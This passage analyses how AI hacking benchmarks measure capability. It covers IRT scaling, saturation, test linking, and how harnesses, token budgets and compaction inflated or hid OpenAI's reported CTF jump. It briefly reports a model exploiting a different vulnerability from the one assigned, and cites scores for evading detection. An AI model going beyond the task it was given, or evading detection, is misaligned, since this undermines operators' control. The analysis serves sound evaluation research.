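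A much larger analysis supports the same conclusion, though it covers safety tests rather than hacking. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied eight benchmarks that measure behaviours such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. The analysis also rejected the assumption of equal discrimination, because discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Hacking skills may well be more closely correlated than these behaviours are, but CAISI's one-parameter model also assumes equal discrimination. CAISI says it chose this model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance.

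Another assumption is that a challenge has the same difficulty for every model. But a newer model's training data may include a published solution to an old challenge, which would make that challenge easier for the model without improving its general ability.

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a shift of this kind between generations of models. A one-parameter statistical model with steadily rising ability reproduces most of the apparent move in recent progress on METR's tasks from short tasks to long ones. Once an AI model solves nearly all the short tasks, further gains can only show up on the longer ones, so the pattern does not necessarily mean that newer models have a special advantage on hard problems.

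To test the simple model, Meng and colleagues used 1,055 programming problems that people had already labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone, then used those estimates to predict results on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 beat the predictions by about 0.40 log-odds, enough to raise a solve rate from 18% to 25%. This is a real departure from the simple model, but it's less than a fifth of OpenAI's 2.15 log-odds jump.

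Meng and colleagues chose these problems because the models answer them directly, without a harness. On METR's tasks, newer models usually run with newer harnesses, so the results don't show whether the model or the harness made the hard tasks easier. OpenAI's CTF results have the same problem if the testing setup changed between August and November.

Finally, IRT needs enough test-takers. An exam may have thousands of candidates, but usually only a few dozen AI models have attempted a benchmark. If every strong model solves a challenge and every weak one fails it, the fitting program can always improve the match by making the curve steeper, so the estimate of *a* grows without limit. If no model solves a challenge, its estimated difficulty also grows without limit.

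*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation tools under 18,000 sets of conditions. It used simulated results, so the true values were known, and based them on realistic difficulties and abilities from six well-known benchmarks. The traditional tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI testing, where many models cluster near the frontier and a few old ones are far less able.

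Statisticians can reduce the problem by adding a mild prior assumption that extreme values are unlikely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in the first half kept 28% of that discrimination in the second without the prior assumption, and 68% with it. They used 192 models, compared with CAISI's 35.

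*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports more encouraging results for small samples. It estimated difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the fit 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. However, each repeat used 11 of the original 12 models, so some agreement was guaranteed. The test shows that no single model determined the result, but a different set of 12 models could give different difficulties.

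OpenAI's two scores are far too little data for a full IRT analysis. Even with results for each challenge, OpenAI would have to estimate dozens of difficulties from the handful of its own models that have taken the test. The 16 attempts per challenge would help by showing how reliably each model solves it, but more attempts by the same models can't replace a wider range of models.

### Why the scale has no "dangerous" mark

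The formulas depend only on the gap between θ and b, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The zero point is a convention, and so is a score of 1,000 on CAISI's scale. A higher score means better odds on the tasks used to build the scale, but it can't be interpreted in terms of harm until someone connects those tasks to harmful ones.

To mark a dangerous level of ability on the scale, a tester would have to place a dangerous task on it, such as breaking into a defended hospital network. The tester would need to run many models on realistic versions of the task and check that success depends on the same ability as the other tests. The table of exploit and CTF scores suggests that it might depend on a different one.

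The tester would also have to decide what chance of success is unacceptable, which is a judgement about risk, not a statistical result. A model that succeeds half the time may be the main concern if an attacker has one valuable target, but a 1% success rate may be enough if the attacker can try thousands of networks. In the one-parameter model, a 1% chance of success corresponds to an ability 4.6 log-odds below the level needed for 50%. This is about 800 points on CAISI's scale, or roughly twice the reported jump, so two people who agree on every measurement could still set very different ability thresholds.

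Time horizons are measured in hours, which mean something outside the test, but a task's length doesn't measure the damage it can do. An expert might need ten minutes to exploit a badly configured server that holds a company's customer records, and a week to solve a competition puzzle that harms nobody. UK AISI says its trend can't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well the measured abilities would work against defended systems. Peters intended horizon plots to give policymakers a trend they could understand, and wrote that the point "isn't to produce definitive risk verdicts".

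## When a test is too easy or too hard to register progress

OpenAI's professional CTF test became obsolete within months of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scoring 76% on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives no CTF score because OpenAI had retired the test as saturated. A test is saturated when models solve nearly everything in it that can be solved. This creates a ceiling effect, where strong models get similar scores even if their abilities differ. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that models of quite different ability all score about zero. Both effects hide progress, and they can make progress between the two extremes look more sudden than it was.

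### Why scores move fastest in the middle

A tester learns the most about a model from a challenge whose outcome is uncertain. If the model is almost sure to solve a challenge, the tester learns little from its success.

IRT makes this precise. In the one-parameter model, a small gain in ability raises the chance of success, P, by P(1 − P) per unit of ability. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result, which measures how much it depends on luck, is also P(1 − P). Statisticians define the information that a challenge gives about ability as the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

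information = [P(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = P(1 − P)

The information a challenge gives about a model's ability peaks at 0.25, when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. It falls to 0.09 when the chance is 10% or 90%, and to about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the challenges. With 30 challenges that a model solves half the time, the standard error is 0.37 log-odds. If the model solved each challenge 95% of the time, the tester would need 158 challenges for the same precision.

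The table shows results for a hypothetical series of models on a test whose challenges are all equally hard. Each model is one log-odds unit more able than the one before.

| Model | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | 5% | |
| Second | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| Third | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| Fourth | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| Fifth | +1 | 73% | 23 points |
| Sixth | +2 | 88% | 15 points |
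| Seventh | +3 | 95% | 7 points |

Ability rises at a constant rate, but the score rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The third, fourth and fifth models score about the same as GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 27%, about 50% and 76%. OpenAI's reported jump therefore falls in the range where scores on its test rise fastest, and steady progress would have looked slower before and after it.

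This doesn't explain why scores were roughly flat from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August. If 27% is GPT-5's professional-level score, the test was already sensitive at that level, with each challenge giving about four fifths of the maximum information. So OpenAI's models probably did make little progress on these tasks then, at least under OpenAI's testing conditions.

GPT-5's 27% also looks much less modest next to its results against people. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in live CTF competitions, and in one of the year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. The teams just above and below it ranked third and seventh in the world. The two results don't conflict, because the live event had different challenges and a different setup, but they give very different impressions of the model.

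### OpenAI's scores after November 2025

On 18 December, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) described GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming, as the strongest model so far on the professional CTFs and partly credited compaction. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched it, which OpenAI took to suggest "no material change in peak CTF performance". In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) said GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, closely matched GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber results.

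OpenAI showed these CTF scores only in charts. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 rated high cybersecurity threat after capture the flag tests* (2026) gives 88% for GPT-5.4, a second-hand figure best treated as approximate. At 88%, each challenge gives less than half the maximum information about a model's ability. If GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex had both scored 88% on 30 equally hard challenges, with independent results, the 95% margin for the difference in their ability would be about 1.6 log-odds. The equal scores would then be compatible with a real gain almost three quarters as large as the reported jump.

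Other tests left more room for scores to rise. On OpenAI's cyber range, a collection of 15 simulated network attacks, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 53% of the scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80%. GPT-5.3-Codex was probably better at hacking, even though the two models' CTF scores were level, but the difference is only four scenarios. GPT-5.4 passed 73%, one scenario fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, and also scored lower on CVE-Bench. The range wasn't close to its ceiling, so the pause in March looks real, perhaps because OpenAI was now comparing a general-purpose model with a specialised one.

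GPT-5.5 saturated the CTF test in April, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI therefore didn't run the test on GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that gives the same model more computing power.

For the GPT-5.6 models in July, OpenAI switched to 63 new challenges, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved them even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, scored 96.7%, about two challenges short of full marks. The new set therefore had little room left to measure further progress the first time OpenAI reported on it, although it could still rank weaker models. The mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and the small GPT-5.6 Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

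OpenAI stopped using CTFs before it tested GPT-6 Astra and relied partly on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known flaws in Chrome's V8 software. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that the model's knowledge of old vulnerabilities had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

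OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control of the target program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did on this version, which shows that progress continued after the CTF scores stopped reflecting it.

### Whether the last challenges were solvable

A score may level off below 100% because the remaining challenges are too hard for current models or because nobody could solve them. A challenge might be impossible because it has a missing file, a misleading description, or a marking program that rejects correct answers.

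Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that faults like these can make a benchmark saturate well below 100%. Epoch AI adjusted for them when it combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. In ExploitGym, for example, models must turn 898 known vulnerabilities into working exploits, but the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow the kind of attack required. Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score, so a model that exploits half of the vulnerabilities scores 77%.

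Such a limit would also change how to interpret OpenAI's jump. If only 80% of the professional CTFs were solvable, GPT-5 would have solved about 34% of the solvable ones, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have solved 95%, already close to the ceiling in November 2025. If the solvable challenges were equally difficult, the gain in ability would be 3.6 log-odds instead of 2.15.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 96.7% is a clue to whether the professional CTFs had such a limit. It shows that nearly all of the 63 newer challenges were solvable, so GPT-5.3-Codex failed most of them because of its own limitations. But if the old professional set had only about 35 challenges, at least some of the 63 came from elsewhere, and the old set could still have contained broken challenges.

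OpenAI has found faults of this kind in other tests. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can discover flaws in browser software, but its public grading program couldn't reliably match a model's result to the right flaw, which limited scores. OpenAI also found that some problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test of research debugging, were unsolvable under test conditions. The best score on that test in March was 8%, so broken problems can make a test look hard, as well as limit scores that are already near the top.

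Some challenges in human competitions also remain unsolved by AI. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) reports that the top team at Insomni'hack solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. One of the other three involved about eight gigabytes of data that the organisers had to hand out physically, another required playing a game on a real console, and the last required tricking the organisers in person. Failing these would reveal little about a model's ability to attack software. At the 2026 DiceCTF qualifiers, by contrast, AI solved every binary exploitation challenge except the hardest, an attack on the Linux kernel, so a later model that solved it would show real progress.

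Testers can check for impossible challenges by having a human expert solve each one under the same conditions as the model. They can also loosen the conditions. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under a token limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, so that task was neither broken nor beyond the model's ability.

### Irregular's hard tier

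Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows how a test can be too hard to register early progress. Irregular keeps its challenges private so that models can't learn the solutions in training, and sorts them into easy, medium and hard tiers. The hard ones require skills such as chaining several vulnerabilities or working out an undocumented protocol. Over about 18 months, success rates on the easy and medium tiers improved steadily, but models scored near zero on the hard tier until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn.

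The same underlying rise in ability could produce steady progress on two tiers and a sudden leap on the third. A model that solves 1% of hard challenges succeeds ten times as often as one that solves 0.1%, a larger proportional gain than OpenAI's reported jump. But if each model attempts 20 such challenges once, both will usually score zero, because the weaker model has a 98% chance of solving none and the stronger one has an 82% chance.

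Models may therefore have improved a lot before mid-2025 without any visible change in their scores on the hard tier. The later rise is still large. Even if the models had been solving 5% of the hard challenges, reaching 60% at equal difficulty would require a gain of about 3.35 log-odds, more than the minimum estimate for OpenAI's jump.

Better models account for only part of the rise. Each point on Irregular's curves is an average over the most capable models of the time, and the harnesses changed too. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and tooling. It had judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no stronger than GPT-5 at offensive work, so the rise probably came from GPT-5, other companies' models or better harnesses.

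Models soon reached the ceiling of the hard tier. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had solved all five of the hard challenges Irregular gave it but only 14 of the 17 medium ones, so Irregular's labels don't always match how difficult the challenges are for models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 challenges at least once. Both still have room to improve at evading detection, where they succeeded on only about 55% of attempts. Even after a model has solved every challenge in a test, the test can still measure how reliably it solves them.

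Scores on Irregular's newer benchmark, FrontierCyber, are again near the bottom of the scale. It asks models to find and exploit zero-days in current software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, including none of the nine in the "elite" tier. Failing all nine is weak evidence that the model can't solve elite challenges, because a model with a 28% chance of solving each one would still fail all nine about one time in 20.

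### Cybench and UK AISI's tasks

Public tests have gone through the same cycle. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level CTFs from four competitions. According to Irregular, most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, but scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Anthropic called Cybench saturated in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from Claude Mythos Preview's results. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) quotes David Slater, whose company Armadin uses AI agents to test security, as saying that his team considered the public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by late 2025.

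UK AISI's 95 CTF tasks cover four levels of difficulty, so one level can still measure progress after models have solved another. Every leading model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

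In a later comparison by UK AISI, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Each score has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the results don't show which model was better. The main reason is the small number of tasks. Both percentages fit a set of 21 tasks with five attempts at each, in which case GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos Preview out of 105 attempts per model. A ceiling effect matters less, because challenges that a model solves 70% of the time are still informative.

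OpenAI has reported two different scores for GPT-5.5 on UK AISI's expert tasks. The GPT-5.5 card gives its single-attempt success rate as 66.7%, while the GPT-5.6 card gives GPT-5.5 a score of 85.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.0%. The scoring, tasks or setup may have changed between the cards, so only scores from the same card are safe to compare. On the GPT-5.6 card, the two models are only ten points apart, and GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the maximum score.

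According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had close results because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated and some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Some commentators took the results as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated its model's abilities, but newer tests such as ExploitBench showed a clear gap between GPT-5.5 and the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. On Epoch AI's combined index, that version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5), although the ranges overlap.

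UK AISI keeps its older tasks useful by making the conditions harder. When it estimates time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, far below the 50 million it has allowed on its advanced CTFs. Without the limit, UK AISI says, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit lets models still be compared, but the horizons understate what the newest ones can do.

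### Replacing a saturated test

When testers replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one, scores usually drop and then climb again. If ability rises steadily, scores on each new test will rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. A journalist could report a "threefold jump" every time models moved through the middle of the latest test's scoring range, even though the pace of progress had never changed.

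How testers choose the new challenges can also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI selected its 63 challenges from those that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. Some of the failures were probably bad luck, so GPT-5.3-Codex would likely do somewhat better if it tried again. Others may reflect weaknesses peculiar to that model, in which case a different model of equal ability would score higher on the new set, and some of the apparent gain over GPT-5.3-Codex would come from the selection.

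Testers can connect two tests by running the same models on both, as OpenAI did when it re-ran o3 and o4-mini on its rebuilt collection in 2025. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could link the professional CTFs to the 63 new challenges the same way. GPT-5.4 is the better link, because a model that has saturated the old test gives little information about how much harder the new one is.

The other method is to keep some of the old challenges in the new test. Suppose each test has its own IRT scale, with zero set at the average difficulty of its challenges. The shared challenges have an average difficulty of +1.5 on the old scale and −1.0 on the new one, so the new scale's zero is 2.5 units higher than the old scale's. Adding 2.5 to an ability on the new scale therefore converts it to the old one. A model with an ability of 0.5 on the new test, where it solves about 62% of challenges of average difficulty,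 has an ability of 3.0 on the old scale and would solve about 95% of such challenges on the old test. This conversion lets a tester extend the old trend line without running the old test again.

The challenges given to both old and new models must be hard enough that the new models sometimes fail and easy enough that the old models sometimes succeed. Otherwise, estimates of the challenges' difficulty are too uncertain to link the old and new models' results.

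The shared challenges also have to stay secret. If newer models have seen the solutions, these challenges might appear to have an average difficulty of −2.0 on the new scale instead of −1.0. The tester would then add 3.5 instead of 2.5 and overstate every new model's ability by a full unit, nearly half of the reported jump. A similar error can occur if the tester gives the newer models a better harness or a larger token budget, because the shared challenges then become easier for reasons unrelated to the models.

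## How testing conditions change the score

OpenAI and Irregular tested the same two models and got conflicting results. On OpenAI's CTFs, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 49 points higher than GPT-5. On Irregular's private challenges, it solved slightly fewer:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

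A gap of three challenges out of 41 could easily be due to chance, so these results don't show that the newer model was weaker. But they do make a gain like OpenAI's very unlikely on these challenges. If the odds of solving each challenge had risen 8.6-fold, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max should have solved about 16 of the medium challenges and four of the hard ones.

Irregular used different puzzles, which may explain part of the conflict, but it also ran the model differently. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use compaction across up to ten context windows. Compaction needs a suitable harness. Irregular had access to one but didn't make full use of the feature, and OpenAI says Irregular didn't have time to experiment with it extensively.

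### What elicitation includes

Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw out a model's best performance. It involves several choices, and each can change the score while the model stays the same:

- The harness determines which tools the model can use, how much of their output it sees, and what happens when it gets stuck.
- More attempts at each challenge raise a pass@k score.
- A turn is one exchange between the model and the harness, usually a command and its output. A turn limit ends the attempt after a fixed number of exchanges, however close the model is to the flag.
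- The token budget limits an attempt by the amount of text instead of the number of turns.
- Compaction lets the model work past the limit of its context window, but a summary may leave out a detail that later turns out to matter.
- Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model writes out before it acts. More reasoning may prevent mistakes, but it uses up the token budget faster.

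In the library puzzle, a model with a low turn limit might find the staff password but run out of turns before finding the second flaw. A model with plenty of turns but no compaction might read so many log files that the password no longer fits in its context window.

Turn limits and token budgets are hard to compare, and a limit of 50 turns can be much stricter than it sounds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 50 turns on a programming benchmark used about 473,000 tokens, while 250 turns used about 16 million. Five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens, presumably because the model rereads its growing history at every turn.

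OpenAI's November card gives the number of attempts and the context windows, but no turn limit, token budget or reasoning effort for the CTFs. Such gaps are common. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on five benchmarks outside hacking and found that 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no turn limit.

### Longer attempts

Until recently, a bigger token budget made little difference, since extra tokens do little to help a model that has lost track of its task. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), most models' success rates levelled off far below the token limit.

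In hacking, the benefit of larger budgets seems to have grown around November 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which UK AISI and Irregular each ran older and newer models on some of their private tasks with unusually large budgets. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used a form of compaction. All the models did better with the larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

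UK AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Stopping at 2 million tokens would therefore understate what the model can do. Even 50 million may be too few to reach a model's maximum success rate, because all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on UK AISI's CTFs were still improving at that limit.

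The same applies to longer attacks. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on its cyber ranges when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on a simulated corporate network rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

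Over those 18 months, better models therefore made far more difference than a tenfold increase in the token budget. But if the number of steps had risen from 1.7 to 9.8 at a constant percentage rate, it would have grown by about 34% every three months, which is less than the largest gain from extra tokens. OpenAI's jump also covers about three months, so a change in testing conditions could account for a large part of it.

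Lyptus found an even larger effect in its study of hacking horizons. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon more than tripled, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, when Lyptus allowed it 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. At the recent doubling time of 5.7 months, new models would take about ten months to make the same gain.

Some of the gain may come from second attempts rather than extra tokens. According to agentlab-fun, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If each rerun started from scratch, the model got a second chance at every failure and kept all its earlier successes. Suppose that attempts are independent and that the success rate falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become five times as long. A second attempt with the original 2 million tokens would then raise the horizon about 2.8-fold, to 8.6 hours. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that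 fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Lyptus could separate the effect of extra tokens from that of second attempts by running every task once, from scratch, with 10 million tokens.

UK AISI avoids this problem by recording how many tokens a model has used when it succeeds, then working out which successes a smaller budget would have prevented. In its *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon at 80% success rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

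The longest tasks gain the most from a larger token budget because they need the most tokens. UK AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, and millions on an hour-long task. A small budget therefore limits the length of task a model can finish, however able it is. It can also understate progress. For models released over the previous year, UK AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

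A tester with a fixed token budget can also split it between several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that models complete by typing commands, but not on CTFs. With 10 million tokens in total, ten short attempts solved 72% of the tasks and one long attempt solved 66%. The short attempts did worse at lower budgets because each one ended before the model had got far enough. Splitting the budget helped newer models less, and slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score.

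### Irregular's change from 50 to 1,000 turns

Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, allowed GPT-5 50 turns per challenge in its August 2025 tests. By December, when it tested GPT-5.2 for OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it allowed 1,000. These are its average success rates for the three models:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of system card | 7 August | 18 November | 11 December |
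| Turn limit | 50 | Not published | 1,000 |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 35% | 41% | 83% |
| Simulated network attacks | 49% | 37% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 43% | 73% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 performed at a similar level in OpenAI's own hacking tests. Yet in Irregular's tests, published 23 days apart, GPT-5.2 succeeded between 1.7 and 2.7 times as often as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Much of that gap probably comes from how Irregular ran its tests rather than from a difference in general hacking ability. The higher turn limit is the obvious candidate, though Irregular may also have changed the challenges, as it had between August and November, when it expanded the set from 36 to 41.

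OpenAI's and Irregular's results differed again a week later. GPT-5.2-Codex, which also used compaction, was OpenAI's best model yet on the professional CTFs. But in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it scored 80%, 79% and 49% in the same three categories, below GPT-5.2 in all three. Irregular's harness may not have suited the two coding models, which both relied on compaction, but OpenAI's challenges may also reward long attempts more.

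### GPT-5 in XBOW's harness

Eight days after GPT-5's system card came out, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) described the model as far better at hacking than OpenAI's tests had suggested. De Moor and Ziegler work at XBOW, which sells an automated system for finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had found GPT-5 no better than o3 on its CTFs. In XBOW's harness, GPT-5 passed 79% of the company's internal benchmark, compared with 55% for the previous best setup, which combined Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. It also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

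XBOW's harness has tools designed for language models, because ordinary hacking software is awkward for them to use. It also runs several agents that specialise in different kinds of vulnerability, and a coordinator that tracks their findings and decides what to try next.

The company has a commercial interest in showing that a harness like its own matters. Its figures also don't measure how much the harness contributed, because de Moor and Ziegler give no benchmark score for GPT-5 outside it. The rise from 55% to 79% shows the effect of changing the model within the same harness. Still, de Moor and Ziegler had got little benefit from o3 in the same system, so GPT-5 was probably a real improvement that didn't show up in OpenAI's test. In August, Irregular also found GPT-5 clearly better than o3, even with only 50 turns.

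OpenAI's test may have missed it because GPT-5 stopped too early. On OpenAI's cyber range, the smaller GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-5, and OpenAI thought this was probably because GPT-5's attempts were typically shorter. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes GPT-5 identifying the right approach and then failing to act on it, sometimes because it judged that the approach wouldn't work. A harness could correct some of these failures by prompting the model to continue or by passing a promising lead to another agent. If GPT-5 also stopped too early on the CTFs, its 27% score was too low, and the reported jump exaggerates the difference between the models.

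De Moor and Ziegler also noticed that GPT-5 often put a long series of commands into a single turn. A turn limit is less of a handicap for a model that works this way than for one that runs one command per turn. A token budget might favour the other model, so the type of limit can affect which model scores higher.

### Splitting the jump into its causes

OpenAI could run both models under both sets of conditions to find out how much of the jump came from the model. In this table, 27% and 76% are the reported scores, and the other two are invented.

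| | One context window | Up to ten windows with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 40% (invented) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 50% (invented) | 76% |

Switching from GPT-5 to the newer model adds 23 points when each has one context window. Giving GPT-5 the extra windows adds 13. These gains total 36 points, but the whole jump is 49. The other 13 points appear only when the newer model also gets the extra windows, which statisticians call an interaction. UK AISI found that newer models benefit more from large budgets, so some interaction is likely here.

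There is no single correct way to divide an interaction, but a common compromise is to average the effect of each change over the two possible orders. Switching models adds 23 points if it comes first and 36 if it comes second, for an average of 29.5. The new conditions add 13 points if they come first and 26 if they come second, for an average of 19.5. With these invented numbers, switching models would account for about 60% of the increase.

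If GPT-5 instead scored 70% with ten windows, most of the capability already existed in August and OpenAI's first test missed it. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 70% with one window, nearly all of the gain came from the model.

OpenAI could still run the missing test even though it didn't train GPT-5 for compaction, because a harness can prompt any model to summarise its work. McFadyen and colleagues used such a harness with GPT-5 on other benchmarks.

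OpenAI has published only the 27% and the 76%. The heading "one context window" is an assumption, since the August card doesn't describe how the harness handled long attempts. GPT-5-Codex, which scored about 50%, provides some indirect evidence. It came out in September, two months before OpenAI's first model trained for compaction. If it ran without compaction, then compaction can explain at most the remaining 26 points of the rise to 76%.

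Other testers have run both models, or close relatives, under the same conditions, but on different challenges. Irregular's November results roughly correspond to the left column and show no gain from the newer model. The CTF results that McFadyen and colleagues analysed are closer to the right column. All ten models had up to 50 million tokens and compaction, including GPT-5 and one listed as "GPT-5.1 Codex", which is either GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or a close relative. Across the ten, newer models solved more of the hard challenges, succeeded more consistently and used fewer tokens on the challenges they could solve. Individual models' scores appear only in a chart, so the size of the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 Codex is unclear.

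This evidence suggests that both the model and the testing conditions contributed to the jump. Compaction doesn't easily explain the September gain, and Irregular's results are hard to explain if the model alone produced the jump. The evidence isn't good enough to put a percentage on either cause.

### Whether compaction is part of the model

Some would object that the two-by-two test separates things that belong together. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use compaction, and customers can use the model that way, so testing it with a single context window may understate what it can do in practice.

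The objection is right about the danger from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself. Attackers would have had compaction, so the 76% is more relevant than the score the model would have gotten without it.

But OpenAI presented the jump as evidence of how fast capabilities were rising, and the cause matters for that claim. If compaction produced half of the gain, the next three months wouldn't bring the same boost without another technique of similar value, because OpenAI can introduce compaction only once. Such techniques may well keep coming, but a forecaster should treat them separately from steady improvement in the models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations using the same methods and the same wide range of budgets.

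Compaction also doesn't always help. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a harness designed for compaction, but didn't find that the model did significantly better than in METR's usual harness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, turned compaction on for tasks where an attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Scores improved slightly overall but fell in some settings. Neither organisation was mainly testing hacking, where compaction may help more, but their results make it less certain that Irregular would have seen a large gain with more time to use compaction.

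### Which score matters for risk

Attackers can also improve a model's performance. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* found that an attacker with eight hours on a single high-end AI chip could raise an agent's performance on InterCode-CTF, the beginners' benchmark, by more than 40%. A company that tests its model in a basic harness is therefore testing a weaker agent than a determined attacker would use.

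People disagree about how many attackers could build a good harness. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a system that found all nine of its target vulnerabilities with an elaborate harness, and none when the model worked autonomously. That harness took months of work and specialist knowledge, which could mean that ordinary attackers are still held back. But the paper argues that state-backed groups and organised criminals already have the skills, and that anyone can copy a harness once someone publishes it.

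The work that goes into preparing an AI agent varies a lot. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), one team in a hacking competition for AI agents spent about 500 hours on a custom harness, while another spent 17 hours, mostly adapting existing tools.

Using a larger token budget takes no skill and little money. In UK AISI's tests with 50 million tokens, an attempt cost around $10 on average and at most $60. Even if good harnesses stay rare, a test with a small token budget underestimates what an unskilled person could do.

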